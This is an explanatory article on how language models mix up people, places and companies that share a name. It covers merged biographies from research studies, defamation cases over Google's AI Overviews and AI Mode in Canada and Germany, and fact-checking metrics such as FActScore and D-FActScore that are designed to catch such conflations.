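# How language models mix up people, places and organizations that share a name

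## What does it mean for a model to confuse namesakes?

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People usually ask these models about people, places and companies by name. When several share a name, the model's answer sometimes describes the wrong one or mixes two of them together. Researchers call each particular person, place, organization or work an entity. Entities that share a name are namesakes, and treating two or more entities as one is conflation.

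Two men named Dick Hanley provide an example. One swam for the United States, won a relay silver medal at the 1956 Olympics in Melbourne, and lived from 1936 to 2022. The other coached American football at Northwestern University and lived from 1894 to 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) had several models write biographies from Wikipedia passages. The biography by Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model that Meta released in 2023, combined the swimmer's birth year, 1936, with the coach's death year, 1970.

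A reader has no reason to suspect a mistake, because the paragraph reads as one life and dying at about thirty-four is early but not unusual. If the dates had been mixed the other way, Hanley would have lived to 127 and anyone would have noticed. Checking each statement doesn't reveal the error either. If the paragraph is split into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information, Wikipedia supports every one of them. The paragraph describes a life nobody lived, yet its factual precision, the share of atomic facts that a reference source supports, is 100%.

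### Merging, substitution and look-alikes

The Hanley text is a merged biography, which presents facts about two or more people as the life of one. Chiang and Lee also print a merged biography of three men named John Hemming. It begins with the explorer and historian of the Incas, but the grammar school it lists is one that a second John Hemming attended, and the Oxford physics degree belongs to a third.

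A model can also merge namesakes within a single sentence. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models documents on two American politicians and asked when Senator Grundy served in the Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama-2-7b combined the two men's terms, answering that Senator Grundy served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

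GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the same period, answered the Grundy question with 1829 to 1838 and didn't mention the other senator. For a reader who wanted Joseph, this is a substitution, meaning that the whole account describes the wrong entity. Substitutions are in one respect harder to catch than merged biographies. A careful check against the right sources will expose a merged biography, because it is false whichever person the reader had in mind, but everything in a substituted biography may be true of the person it describes, so the error is visible only when the answer is compared with the question.

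Those models are old now, but newer ones with live web search still confuse namesakes. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) sent four of them 2,400 requests in July 2026, asking for the best estate agent, car dealer or insurance broker in five European cities. For Warsaw, 4.7% of the citations led to local businesses in Warsaw, Indiana, a town with its own Toyota, Nissan and Chevrolet dealers. Dublin, Ohio, appeared in answers about Ireland. Of the 119 answers about Ireland that seemed to recommend an individual, 23 no longer counted after Żatuchin removed people and firms in America.

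Models can also confuse companies that share a name, even when their cities don't. Tallinn and Minot, North Dakota, each have a car dealer called Ideal Auto, and Waukesha, Wisconsin, has an Ideal Auto Sales. Pages from both American firms appeared among the sources for the Baltic answers, though this doesn't show that any answer described either firm. Żatuchin discloses a commercial interest in a firm that sells measurements of AI visibility, but at least the wrong-city count rests on addresses and cited pages that others could check.

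Models sometimes mix up people whose names differ. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The question describes a physicist who contributed greatly to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity. That rules out Einstein, yet a model may still answer "Einstein" because so much text ties relativity to him. The similarity between the two physicists' careers causes the confusion, as the shared name does for the Hanleys.

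### Where a biography comes from

A model can write a biography in two ways, and a name can mislead it in both.

In the simpler case, the model answers from memory, using only the weights it learned in training, which are the numbers that determine its output. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece more likely. This procedure doesn't create a separate record for each person. An encyclopedia has one page for the swimmer and another for the coach, but both men appear as "Dick Hanley" in the training text, and only the surrounding words, such as "freestyle" or "Northwestern", differ.

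Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*, regard this as the root of the trouble: models learn from strings of characters, without stable identifiers for the things those strings denote. Their standard example is Munich, which is a city in Bavaria and also a 2005 film. (This Hu is Yujia Hu. The Fermi example comes from Yangfan Hu. Surnames are no better than full names.)

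When a request supplies only a name, the model starts from whatever training has tied to that name. The first sentence it writes becomes part of the text it continues. If that sentence describes the wrong bearer of the name, the rest may stay consistent with it and produce a substitution. If it describes the swimmer, the word "swimmer" makes details from the swimmer's life more likely in later sentences but doesn't guarantee them. A date from the coach's life can still be the most likely continuation.

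Controlled experiments on how models store facts often exclude namesakes by design. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), for example, trains models on invented biographies in which no two people share a name. It draws first and middle names from a list of 900 and surnames from a list of 1,000, which allows 810 million combinations. Excluding namesakes is a sensible way to keep the experiment clean, but it means the results don't show how models handle them.

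The other way is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model writes from documents selected by a search component called the retriever. These documents are placed in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. In the Hanley experiment, the retriever received a request for a bio of the name and returned five Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. The prompt included an instruction to write from those passages alone.

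A shared name can therefore cause errors both when the retriever selects passages and when the model writes from them. The retriever compares the request with stored text, and a passage about the coach matches "Dick Hanley" about as well as a passage about the swimmer. If it returns only the coach's passages, a request about the swimmer has already gone wrong before the model starts writing. If it returns passages about both men, the model has to keep them apart. Llama-2 merged them even though the prompt kept the passage titles, including the label in brackets that Wikipedia adds to tell the Hanleys apart.

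Commercial chatbots can combine memory with web search, and a user can't always tell which one produced an answer. Żatuchin requested a web search for all 2,400 answers, but 177 had no citations. Some of those were presumably written from memory.

### Why names identify people poorly

The simplest reason models confuse namesakes is that one name can belong to many people, places or organizations. Chiang and Lee drew 500 shared names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that could go under one title, and found an average of 4.6 entities per name. Wikipedia covers only people and things its editors consider notable, so the real number is larger, probably much larger for common names.

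Language models store many such namesakes in their weights. Yujia Hu and colleagues extracted 38.4 million statements from GPT-5.1, a commercial OpenAI model, and sorted them by entity. They found 131,990 entities that shared 41,275 names, a little over three per name. "Faculty of Law" appeared more than 300 times, each time for a different university.

Matching strings is not enough to tell entities apart, because entities can share a name or have more than one. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) gives the examples of "Obama", which can mean Barack or Michelle, and a rugby team that goes by both "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby". A system that too readily treats different names as different entities will count this team as two.

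The best-known bearer of a name is called the head entity, and the less-known bearers are tail entities. A model usually learns from more text about the head entity than about the tail entities. This imbalance affects even first names. *You are grounded!* (2020), a study of earlier language models, pairs Abraham with Lincoln and Albert with Einstein.

The evidence that models always choose the most famous bearer of a name is weaker than one would expect. Chiang and Lee studied biographies that 2023 models wrote from retrieved passages, looking at cases where the passages covered several people but the biography described only one. The models had picked the person with the most-viewed Wikipedia page in only 45% to 55% of these cases. Yangfan Hu and colleagues tested more recent models answering from memory and found fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. Their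 pairs have different names, so the result doesn't apply directly to namesakes, but it is evidence against a simple rule that models choose the more famous person.

The wording of a question can also imply that a name belongs to only one person, as "Who is Dick Hanley?" does. Chiang and Lee's prompt asked for a biography of "the person", in the singular, though the passages that followed could describe two or three people. A model that takes such a request literally has to produce one life, and merging the people is one way to do so. Part of the mistake was therefore already in the request, but this doesn't excuse the result, because Chiang and Lee also warned the model that some passages might be irrelevant.

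### Questions that settle who is meant, and questions that don't

Disambiguation is working out which entity a name refers to in a given context. Whether it can succeed depends first on how much the question specifies. "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", an example from Lee and colleagues, could be about the basketball player or a mycologist of the same name. Adding "the mycologist" makes clear which one is meant.

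Context can show which namesake is meant, even without a label. "Munich" must mean the film in a list of the actor Mathieu Amalric's notable works, and the city in a list of Europe's major cities. Yujia Hu and colleagues build on this by storing a short description beside each name, so that later statements about the film aren't grouped with those about the city.

A model can confuse two people even when the question contains enough information to tell them apart. Yangfan Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, and each question included a fact that ruled out one of the two. Given only the question and the two names, without search, models from four families chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%. The deciding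 fact helps only if the model can connect it with the right person, which the models often failed to do from memory.

Questions that leave open which namesake is meant need a different standard, because no single namesake is the right one. Lee and colleagues sort the possible answers into five types. In one of their examples, the question is which state Judge Day was born in, and the documents supplied are about three judges with that name.

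| Type of answer | What it looks like for Judge Day |
|---|---|
| Complete | Charles Bernard Day in Alabama, Edward William Day in Rhode Island, William Louis Day in Ohio |
| Partial | William Louis Day in Ohio and Charles Bernard Day in Alabama, with the third judge missing |
| Ambiguous | Ohio, with no word on which Judge Day is meant |
| Merged | All three states, given as the birthplace of a single Judge Day |
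| None | The documents do not give the information |

Lee and colleagues consider the merged answer the most problematic, which seems right, since it can leave the reader with a belief that is true of nobody. They are more forgiving of the ambiguous answer. When one namesake is much more likely than the rest, answering for that one can be more useful than declining. Most people who ask about Michael Jordan, for example, mean the basketball player. There is no such obvious candidate for Judge Day, so the same kind of short answer is closer to a guess. In either case, saying which namesake the answer describes takes a few words and removes most of the risk.

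A model can also ask which namesake the user means. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the four models in Żatuchin's study, did this for 66 of 105 Irish requests, asking which Dublin the user meant, but never for Vilnius or Tallinn, which have no American namesake. The other three models answered without asking, in some cases about Dublin, Ohio. Whether "the best car dealer in Dublin" is ambiguous is debatable. Most people would take it to mean Dublin, Ireland, and a user there might find the question tiresome.

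The request for Dick Hanley's biography was also open. A good answer could have described the swimmer, the coach, or both in turn.

When Llama-2 gave the swimmer the coach's year of death, it may have picked the wrong record. That would be a misattribution, which attaches a fact that is true of one entity to another. The model may instead have made the year up, which would be a fabrication, a claim that is true of no entity and comes from no source.

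## Has this happened to real people and companies?

A single wrong year doesn't show whether a model took a fact from someone else's life or invented it. A false criminal record contains more detail, so reporters and courts can sometimes find the person it really describes. Three recent disputes over Google's search engine, one in Canada and two in Germany, offer such evidence.

### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

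Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who became famous in the 1990s. He was due to play on December 19, 2025, for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax. Its leaders cancelled the concert after community members searched for him on Google and read the AI Overview, an AI-written summary that often appears above the ordinary search results.

That summary falsely said MacIsaac had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring, assaulting a woman and attempting to assault a minor, and was on the national sex offender registry. He listed these claims for The Canadian Press, whose story iNFOnews published as *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender*. His only known legal trouble involved marijuana, and the judge gave him an absolute discharge in 2001.

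The convictions seem to be another man's. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) describes him as a resident of Newfoundland and Labrador with the same last name. The paper also reports that when someone searched for the fiddler's name and a town connected to the other man, Google returned a summary claiming that MacIsaac had been "convicted of sexual assault". One would expect this result if the town led the search to reports about the other man and the model then attached them to the name in the query.

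Google's spokesperson commented only in general terms, referring to features that "misinterpret web content or miss some context". The First Nation apologized to MacIsaac for a "mistaken identity caused by an AI error" and told him he would be welcome to perform there in future.

Accounts differ on how much of their names the two men share. The Globe and Mail, The Canadian Press and National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026) all say they share a surname. Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler*, writes of "a similar name", and Mixmag Asia's *Venue in Canada cancels gig after AI wrongly identifies artist* refers to "someone of the same name". The surname version is better supported, and the other two could easily be loose wordings of it.

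If both men were called Ashley MacIsaac, Google's system could have told them apart only by context, such as a town or an occupation. If they share just a surname, the first name should have been enough, and the system either didn't use it or didn't have it. News reports usually give a full name once and the surname after that, so a passage from the middle of a court report might include only the name "MacIsaac". That could explain how the system confused two people with different first names, though this is a guess.

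In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least $1.5 million. He argued that Google was liable for the statements, for their foreseeable repetition by others, and for the overview's "defective design". He also complained that Google had never contacted him to apologize or retract the statements.

By May, Google's overviews supported his account. According to National Post, a search for the Newfoundland man's offences now returned a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician.

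A notice of discontinuance ended the case on July 29, 2026, before any decision, Ridder (2026) reported the following month in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. The notice gives no reason, and neither MacIsaac nor Google answered Ridder's questions. MacIsaac had said in December that he couldn't afford a lawsuit lasting years, but nothing public shows whether money, a settlement or something else ended the case.

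### Two Munich publishers

In January 2026, a Google search for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that confirmed the suspicion, then listed warning signs and advice for victims. The publisher supposedly lured customers into subscription traps, sent bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that never took place, and kept changing its name. One overview also named a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. Google's autocomplete suggested the word "scam" when users typed the company's name.

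The two companies told Munich Regional Court I (2026) that the overview had mixed in facts about businesses unconnected to them, and they supported this with sworn statements. Google's later overviews for similar searches were further evidence, because they contained warnings not to confuse the publisher with a "dubious" firm.

Google disputed the mix-up. It said it had no way of knowing that the companies were unconnected, and it pointed to reviews in which the publishers' own customers complained of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and changes of name. Some of the overview may therefore have come from real complaints about the right company. But none of the complaints listed in the judgment involved invented phone calls or Premium Gold packages. The overview also mentioned bills for "business listings", which seem more likely to come from a directory seller than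 a magazine publisher.

The published judgment leaves out the names of the publishers and of most of the other firms, so we can't tell from it whether a similar name caused the confusion. The case is good evidence that Google's system attributed other companies' conduct to the publishers, but weaker evidence that it mixes up companies because they share a name.

The publishers' lawyers complained to Google on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. On May 28, the court granted most of the publishers' requests in an interim injunction (case 26 O 869/26). It forbids Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

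### Who makes the statement?

The Munich case depended on whether the statements were Google's own. German law treats the operator of an ordinary search engine as an indirect participant in any wrong committed on a page it lists. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the operator becomes liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google claimed this protection, arguing that it merely displayed other people's information automatically.

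The judges disagreed and held Google directly liable. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) sets out their reasoning. A list of links sends readers to other people's pages, but the overview evaluated and combined those pages "in its own words and according to its own structure". Its most damaging claim, that the publishers were connected to the disreputable firms, appeared in none of the pages it cited. Only Google controls the system and could have compared the text with its sources before showing it.

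This reasoning applies especially well to mix-ups, because each cited page may have been accurate about the company it described, and the falsehood arose only when Google's system combined the pages. The websites had said nothing about the publishers, so the publishers would have had no case against them. The court saw that nobody would be liable if Google weren't.

Google also argued that users know AI text can be wrong and can check the links themselves. The court answered that the overview was understandable on its own and gave no sign of being unreliable. It compared the overview to a newspaper teaser, which a publisher is liable for even if readers never open the article. Links are also a poor remedy for this kind of error, though the court did not make this point. A reader who follows one finds a real warning about a real scam, and has to notice that it concerns a different company.

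Two more of Google's defences failed. Courts had spared search engines a general duty to check their results because the internet would be hard to use without them, but the judges found that people can use the internet well without AI Overviews. Google also pointed out that the offending text had already disappeared. The judges replied that the algorithms could produce it again and that Google had given no binding promise to prevent this.

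On June 11 Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final". The company said that overviews "reflect the information that exists on the web" and repeated that people can verify what they read. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) appeared four days later, but it is unclear whether Google has filed an appeal. Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address the broader question through another case. Vetrugno notes that a court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law in May 2026 and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

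The Ontario court would have faced the same question. Canada's Supreme Court decided in 2011, in *Crookes v. Newton*, that merely linking to a defamatory page doesn't count as publishing it. Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer who wasn't involved in MacIsaac's case, told National Post that Google would struggle to rely on this decision, because an overview is a summary that Google publishes itself. The lawsuit is over, so the court won't rule on his argument.

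### A physician with another professor's conviction

A second German court applied the Munich reasoning to a person in September 2026. The plaintiff was a professor who had been chief physician at a university hospital until the end of June. On August 28 a colleague told him how Google's AI Mode had answered a search for his name with the word "Freistellung", which means release from one's duties. AI Mode is a part of Google's search that writes longer replies.

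Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, summarizes the text. The physician had supposedly harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job over it, received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion and left with a six-figure settlement. The events were real but concerned a different former professor, who according to Schebitz was apparently another former senior employee of the same hospital.

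The evidence for a mix-up is stronger here than in Munich. The physician swore that the claims were false, and *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the judges already knew the criminal case had been against someone else. The newspaper articles that AI Mode linked as sources didn't mention the physician's name.

Neither account suggests that the two professors share a name. They seem to have held senior positions at the same workplace, and both had left. German newspapers often withhold the names of people in criminal cases. If these articles described only a senior doctor at a particular hospital, the physician fitted that description, and the search combined his name with a word about leaving a job. In that case, the system would have filled in a missing name with the wrong person's, rather than confused two people with the same name. The public accounts don't establish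 which happened.

The physician wrote to Google on the day he found out, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning on September 15 didn't help either. On September 24 the Aachen Regional Court, in case 8 O 268/26, issued an interim injunction against three versions of the text. The court held that Google could easily have checked the statements, and wrote that Google's own AI would have found them false if given the physician's objections. Pfitzer mentions no test supporting this claim, but it is plausible because Google's system later produced warnings about the confusion in both the Munich and MacIsaac cases.

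Some disputes about the accuracy of AI answers don't involve a second person or company. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed an application by plastic surgeons who objected to an AI overview of penis enlargement surgery. The judges found the summary "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit*. The surgeons had complained about medical information, and nobody had mistaken them for someone else. Later that month a Hamburg court ruled on a chatbot's false statement, which Vetrugno calls a fabrication. Such cases matter for the law, but they aren't evidence that models confuse people.

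### How far the cases can take us

Lawsuits and news stories can't show how often mix-ups happen, because a mix-up reaches the public when the false statement is serious and the victim has the means to object. If Google's overview had only given MacIsaac the wrong birthplace, no newspaper would have covered it. Many victims may never find out. MacIsaac learned of the error only when a community refused to let him play, and the physician only because a colleague had looked him up. MacIsaac can't know whether an earlier concert in Mexico was cancelled for the same reason, though he has wondered about it.

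General accuracy figures don't show how often mix-ups happen. The Decoder cites an analysis by the startup Oumi in which AI Overviews answered 91% of questions correctly, but the other 9% includes errors of every kind. Estimating the rate of mix-ups would require tests that count them separately. We also can't conclude much from the fact that all three disputes involve Google. So many people use its search that even a system that rarely mixed people up would produce some victims.

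Outsiders also can't easily tell what went wrong inside the system. The links beside an overview show pages that may support its text, but they don't show everything the model read. Oumi couldn't find support in the linked pages for 56% of the correct answers. In the Aachen case, the physician's name could therefore have come from the query, an unlinked page or the model's memory.

Victims can save a screenshot of the answer, but the accounts of these three disputes don't list the pages that Google's system actually used. Repeating the search doesn't recover that list. LG Berlin II (2026), a Berlin court, noted in a dispute about perfume recommendations that Google's AI writes a new text for every query, so nobody can count on getting the same one twice.

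## How can every statement in a biography be true and the biography false?

To measure how often models combine facts about different people in one biography, a test must count such a biography as an error. The best-known method for scoring biographies can give it a perfect score.

### Scoring a biography fact by fact

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored atomic facts instead of sentences because a long answer is rarely all true or all false. Even among ChatGPT's individual sentences, 40% mixed supported and unsupported claims.

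They asked three systems for a bio of each of 183 people, ranging from famous to very obscure and coming from all parts of the world. OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a draft by InstructGPT. Professional fact-checkers then compared the facts with English Wikipedia and labelled each one supported, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. The score of a text is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports:

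$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

Here $y$ is the text, $A_y$ is the list of its atomic facts, $|A_y|$ is the number of facts in it, and $C$ is the knowledge source, in this case Wikipedia. The term in brackets is 1 if $C$ supports the fact $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. A model's FActScore is the average over all the texts it wrote, leaving out the requests it declined.

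InstructGPT scored 42.5% on FActScore, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. Scores fell steeply for less-known people. ChatGPT's dropped from 80% for the most prominent group to 16% for the least known, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it could look people up. Some of the false statements about obscure people may be facts about their namesakes, but FActScore can't show how many because it counts both these and invented facts as unsupported.

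Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. One model splits the text into facts, and another uses passages from Wikipedia to label each fact true or false. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score.

### How a merged life gets full marks

The formula scores each fact independently. A checker that sees only the claim that Dick Hanley died on December 16, 1970, can't tell that the paragraph was describing a swimmer, so it accepts the coach's date of death.

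Min and colleagues stated that their score assumes pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Wikipedia comes close to meeting that assumption for any one person, but the assumption fails for the name "Dick Hanley" because Wikipedia has two birth years and two death years for it.

The original program would probably have caught the Hanley error, though. It takes passages only from the page of the person the request is about, and the swimmer's page doesn't give the coach's date of death. It could use a single page because the names came from a list of specific people. Chiang and Lee started with names, so no single page was the right one, and they followed the published definition, which accepts support from anywhere in Wikipedia. Their criticism therefore applies more to the definition than to the original program.

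A checker who knows in advance who is meant can also spot substitutions. When Min and colleagues asked for a biography of John Estes, one generated text described William Estes, an actor in the police drama *Blue Bloods*. The annotators labelled those facts irrelevant, and the published percentages add up only if irrelevant facts count against the score.

Accurate citations don't solve the problem either. Citation recall, a common measure, is the share of all sentences that cite passages supporting them. A biography could cite the swimmer's page for Hanley's birth and the coach's page for his death and still score perfectly, because the measure doesn't check whether the two pages are about the same man.

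Chiang and Lee made this argument without observing such a case. The models in their study had citation recall of only 55% to 73%, so the biographies weren't well cited. Min and colleagues had already found that PerplexityAI attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation barely indicated whether a sentence was supported.

### Checking each life against one page

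Chiang and Lee's alternative is D-FActScore, short for Disambig-FActScore. It uses the same atomic facts but sorts them into groups before checking them. Two facts belong in one group if a reader without outside knowledge would take them to concern the same individual. The method then links each group to the person in Wikipedia who fits it best, and checks the group against that person's page alone:

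$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[C_i^{*} \text{ supports } a]$$

$N$ is the number of groups, $A_{y,i}$ is the $i$-th group, and $C_i^{*}$ is the page linked to that group. The best-fitting page is the one that supports the largest share of the group's facts. Checking every Wikipedia page would take too long, so the automatic version checks only the pages of people who appear in the retrieved passages.

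Suppose a biography of "Maria Lund" contains ten statements. Six are true only of a botanist with that name, three are true only of a painter with that name, and one is true of nobody. FActScore accepts nine of the ten and gives the biography 90%, even though those nine describe two different people.

If the text reads as one person's life, D-FActScore puts all ten facts in one group and links the group to the botanist, whose page supports the most facts. Only six facts pass, so the score is 60%. The invented fact lowers the score by 10 points under either method, and merging the two women lowers it by another 30 under D-FActScore. If the text had introduced "another Maria Lund, a painter" before the painter's facts, D-FActScore would have made two groups and linked each to its own page. Nine facts would pass, and D-FActScore would also be 90%.

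D-FActScore can detect a biography that merges different people, but it can't detect an accurate biography of the wrong person unless someone specifies the right person beforehand. If a user wanted the botanist and received an accurate life of the painter, the method would link the text to the painter and give it 100%.

The biography that combined three men named John Hemming is a real example of the difference. It scores 100% on FActScore but 71% on D-FActScore. It starts with the historian's birth in Vancouver and childhood in England, then gives him the second man's grammar school and the third man's physics degree. Readers expect school and university to follow childhood, so they can't see where the text switches from one man to another. The historian's page supports neither the school nor the degree, so these facts fail under D-FActScore.

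A biography of Joseph F. Smith from the same study also covers more than one man, but it introduces them separately, one as a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, born in 1838, and the other as a Pennsylvania politician, born in 1920. Both scores are 87%. The text contains errors, but it doesn't merge the two men.

### Results for 500 shared names

Chiang and Lee's collection, AmbigBio, contains 500 shared names. For each name, the models wrote from five retrieved passages, which covered an estimated average of 2.2 people with that name.

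Three freelance fact-checkers annotated 300 of the biographies, 100 each from ChatGPT, Llama-2-13b-chat and Tulu-v2-13b-dpo, another open model built on Llama 2. The annotators first judged from the text alone how many people it seemed to describe, and matched each person to a Wikipedia page. They then checked every fact against the matching page. If the page didn't support a fact, they looked for it on the namesakes' pages. Each text contained about 21 facts. Chiang and Lee also scored the 300 texts automatically, using GPT-3.5 to sort the facts and ChatGPT to check them.

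| Model | Human FActScore | Human D-FActScore | Automatic FActScore | Automatic D-FActScore | People a reader would count | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The scores are percentages, and the counts in the last two columns come from the human annotators.

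The drop from FActScore to D-FActScore roughly measures how much a model merges different people. In the human scores, it is 16.4 points for Llama, 8.7 for Tulu and 6.2 for ChatGPT. The last two columns suggest that Llama did worst because its biographies drew on 1.7 people on average but nearly always read as the life of one. ChatGPT usually described two or more people and made clear that they were different.

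The two measures also rank the models differently. Llama scores 2.9 points higher than Tulu on FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee read the texts and found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which keeps the individual facts correct. Tulu copied less faithfully but was better at telling the people apart, so a developer who chose between them by FActScore would have picked the model that more often merges different people.

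Making the model larger helped very little. Chiang and Lee scored five models automatically on all 500 names. Llama-2-70b-chat reached 86.4%, and the 13b version, with less than a fifth as many weights, reached 86.0%. With different worked examples in the prompt, the difference was 2.4 points. The larger model included more people per biography, 2.1 instead of 1.6, and readers could tell more of them apart, but it still blended some of them.

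Fame didn't explain much either. When a biography described only one of several retrieved namesakes, the models had picked the most-viewed one about half the time, roughly the rate expected from choosing at random between two people. This is weak evidence about models answering from memory, because here the models were given passages about the lesser-known person.

### How far to trust these numbers

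Chiang and Lee's prompt asked for a biography of "the person" and included two worked examples, each with a sample answer about one individual, even when the name in the example was shared. This strongly hinted that the answer should be about one person, which can explain why Llama wrote a single biography. It doesn't explain why Llama filled that biography with facts from two lives, because a model could have followed the hint by writing about only one of the people with that name. ChatGPT received the same prompt and usually described more than one person.

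Chiang and Lee also tried worked examples whose names belonged to only one person in Wikipedia. The examples with shared names gave slightly better scores than these for ChatGPT and both Llamas, but slightly worse scores for Tulu and Vicuna, a fifth model. A prompt that explicitly allowed for several people with the same name would have been a more useful comparison.

The automatic scores are a bigger problem, because they show much less merging than the human scores. Llama's drop is 8.9 points instead of 16.4, and ChatGPT's is 2.4 instead of 6.2. The ranking also stays the same, with Tulu ahead of Llama on both automatic measures. In the larger automatic test, the ranking changed with one set of worked examples but not with the other. So the finding that FActScore and D-FActScore can disagree about which model is better rests mainly on 200 texts that people checked.

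Human verdicts are also inexact. When two annotators labelled the same ten Llama biographies, they agreed on only 74% of the facts, but they agreed on how many people the text seemed to describe for nine of the ten. The evidence that Llama merged people is therefore fairly solid, and more reliable than the figure of 16.4 points.

All five models date from 2023, and nobody appears to have published AmbigBio results for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the drop for current models is unknown. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilds the FActScore program with open models and keeps the assumption that a source doesn't conflict with itself, but it rescores the biographies from 2023, so it doesn't measure the drop for current models either.

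*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses newer biographies of 524 computer scientists, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checks them in the opposite direction, starting from a list of known facts about each scientist and testing whether the biography is consistent with them. This would expose a biography of the wrong person, but it could easily miss one that merges two people, because a namesake's prize might not contradict anything on the list. The scientists were also not chosen for sharing a name with someone else.

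*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests whether models can tell if two mentions in historical sources refer to the same person from the Mongol era. In five of the cases, two different people have identical names. Given only the names, all five models failed every time, because nothing in the names could distinguish the people. When the models also saw passages from the sources, they got 24 of the 25 answers right and abstained on the other.

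Models can evidently use dates, relatives and political setting to tell namesakes apart when asked to. But this evidence comes from only five cases, and the question itself suggests that there may be two people, which a request for a biography does not.

### Rewriting claims to stand alone

Newer fact-checking methods still split a text into claims, but they are meant to add the context each claim needs. FActScore's splitting can leave a fragment such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which no one can check without knowing who "his" refers to. Rewriting the claim replaces "his" with the person's name, but that may not be enough for a merged biography, because the people in it share that name.

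In *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), a model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, extracts the claims worth checking, and replaces pronouns with what they refer to. Each claim then becomes a separate Google query, and a model judges it from up to ten search results. Human raters preferred VERISCORE's extracted claims to those from SAFE, an earlier method, 93% of the time.

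However, no step in VeriScore checks that the claims are all about the same person. A claim that Dick Hanley died in 1970 has a full name and a date, so it looks complete, and a search for it would find the coach. The extraction instructions ask for details that help identify people, so the claim might sometimes include "swimmer", but nothing guarantees it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and still sends each claim to the search engine separately.

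*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) addresses shared names directly. One example is Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer who has a namesake in athletics. If a text about the footballer credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships, the bare claim that Ann Jansson won it looks true, because a page about the athlete supports it. That page doesn't support the claim if it specifies "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer".

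Too much detail causes a different error. If the claim also includes her birth date and her club, a good source that omits them can't confirm it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore look for the shortest description that picks out the right person, and they call the resulting claim a molecular fact. In their method, GPT-4 Turbo identifies the subject of a claim and determines from memory whether several people share that name. If so, it chooses a kind of description, such as profession or year of birth, and rewrites the claim using the original text.

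The test used 726 claims from the AmbigBio biographies. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on the right person's page. Rewriting raised overall accuracy from 68.7% to 74.7%. The claims that matter most here are those humans had labelled unsupported, and accuracy on them rose from 22.4% to 38.8%. Two simpler ways of rewriting reached 31.9% and 33.6% on the same claims.

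Even with the best rewriting, the checker misjudged about six in ten of the unsupported claims. Judging by the published percentages, only about 116 of the 726 claims were unsupported, so the improvement was about 19 claims. When Gunjal and Durrett reviewed 25 of the rewritten claims by hand, six were still ambiguous.

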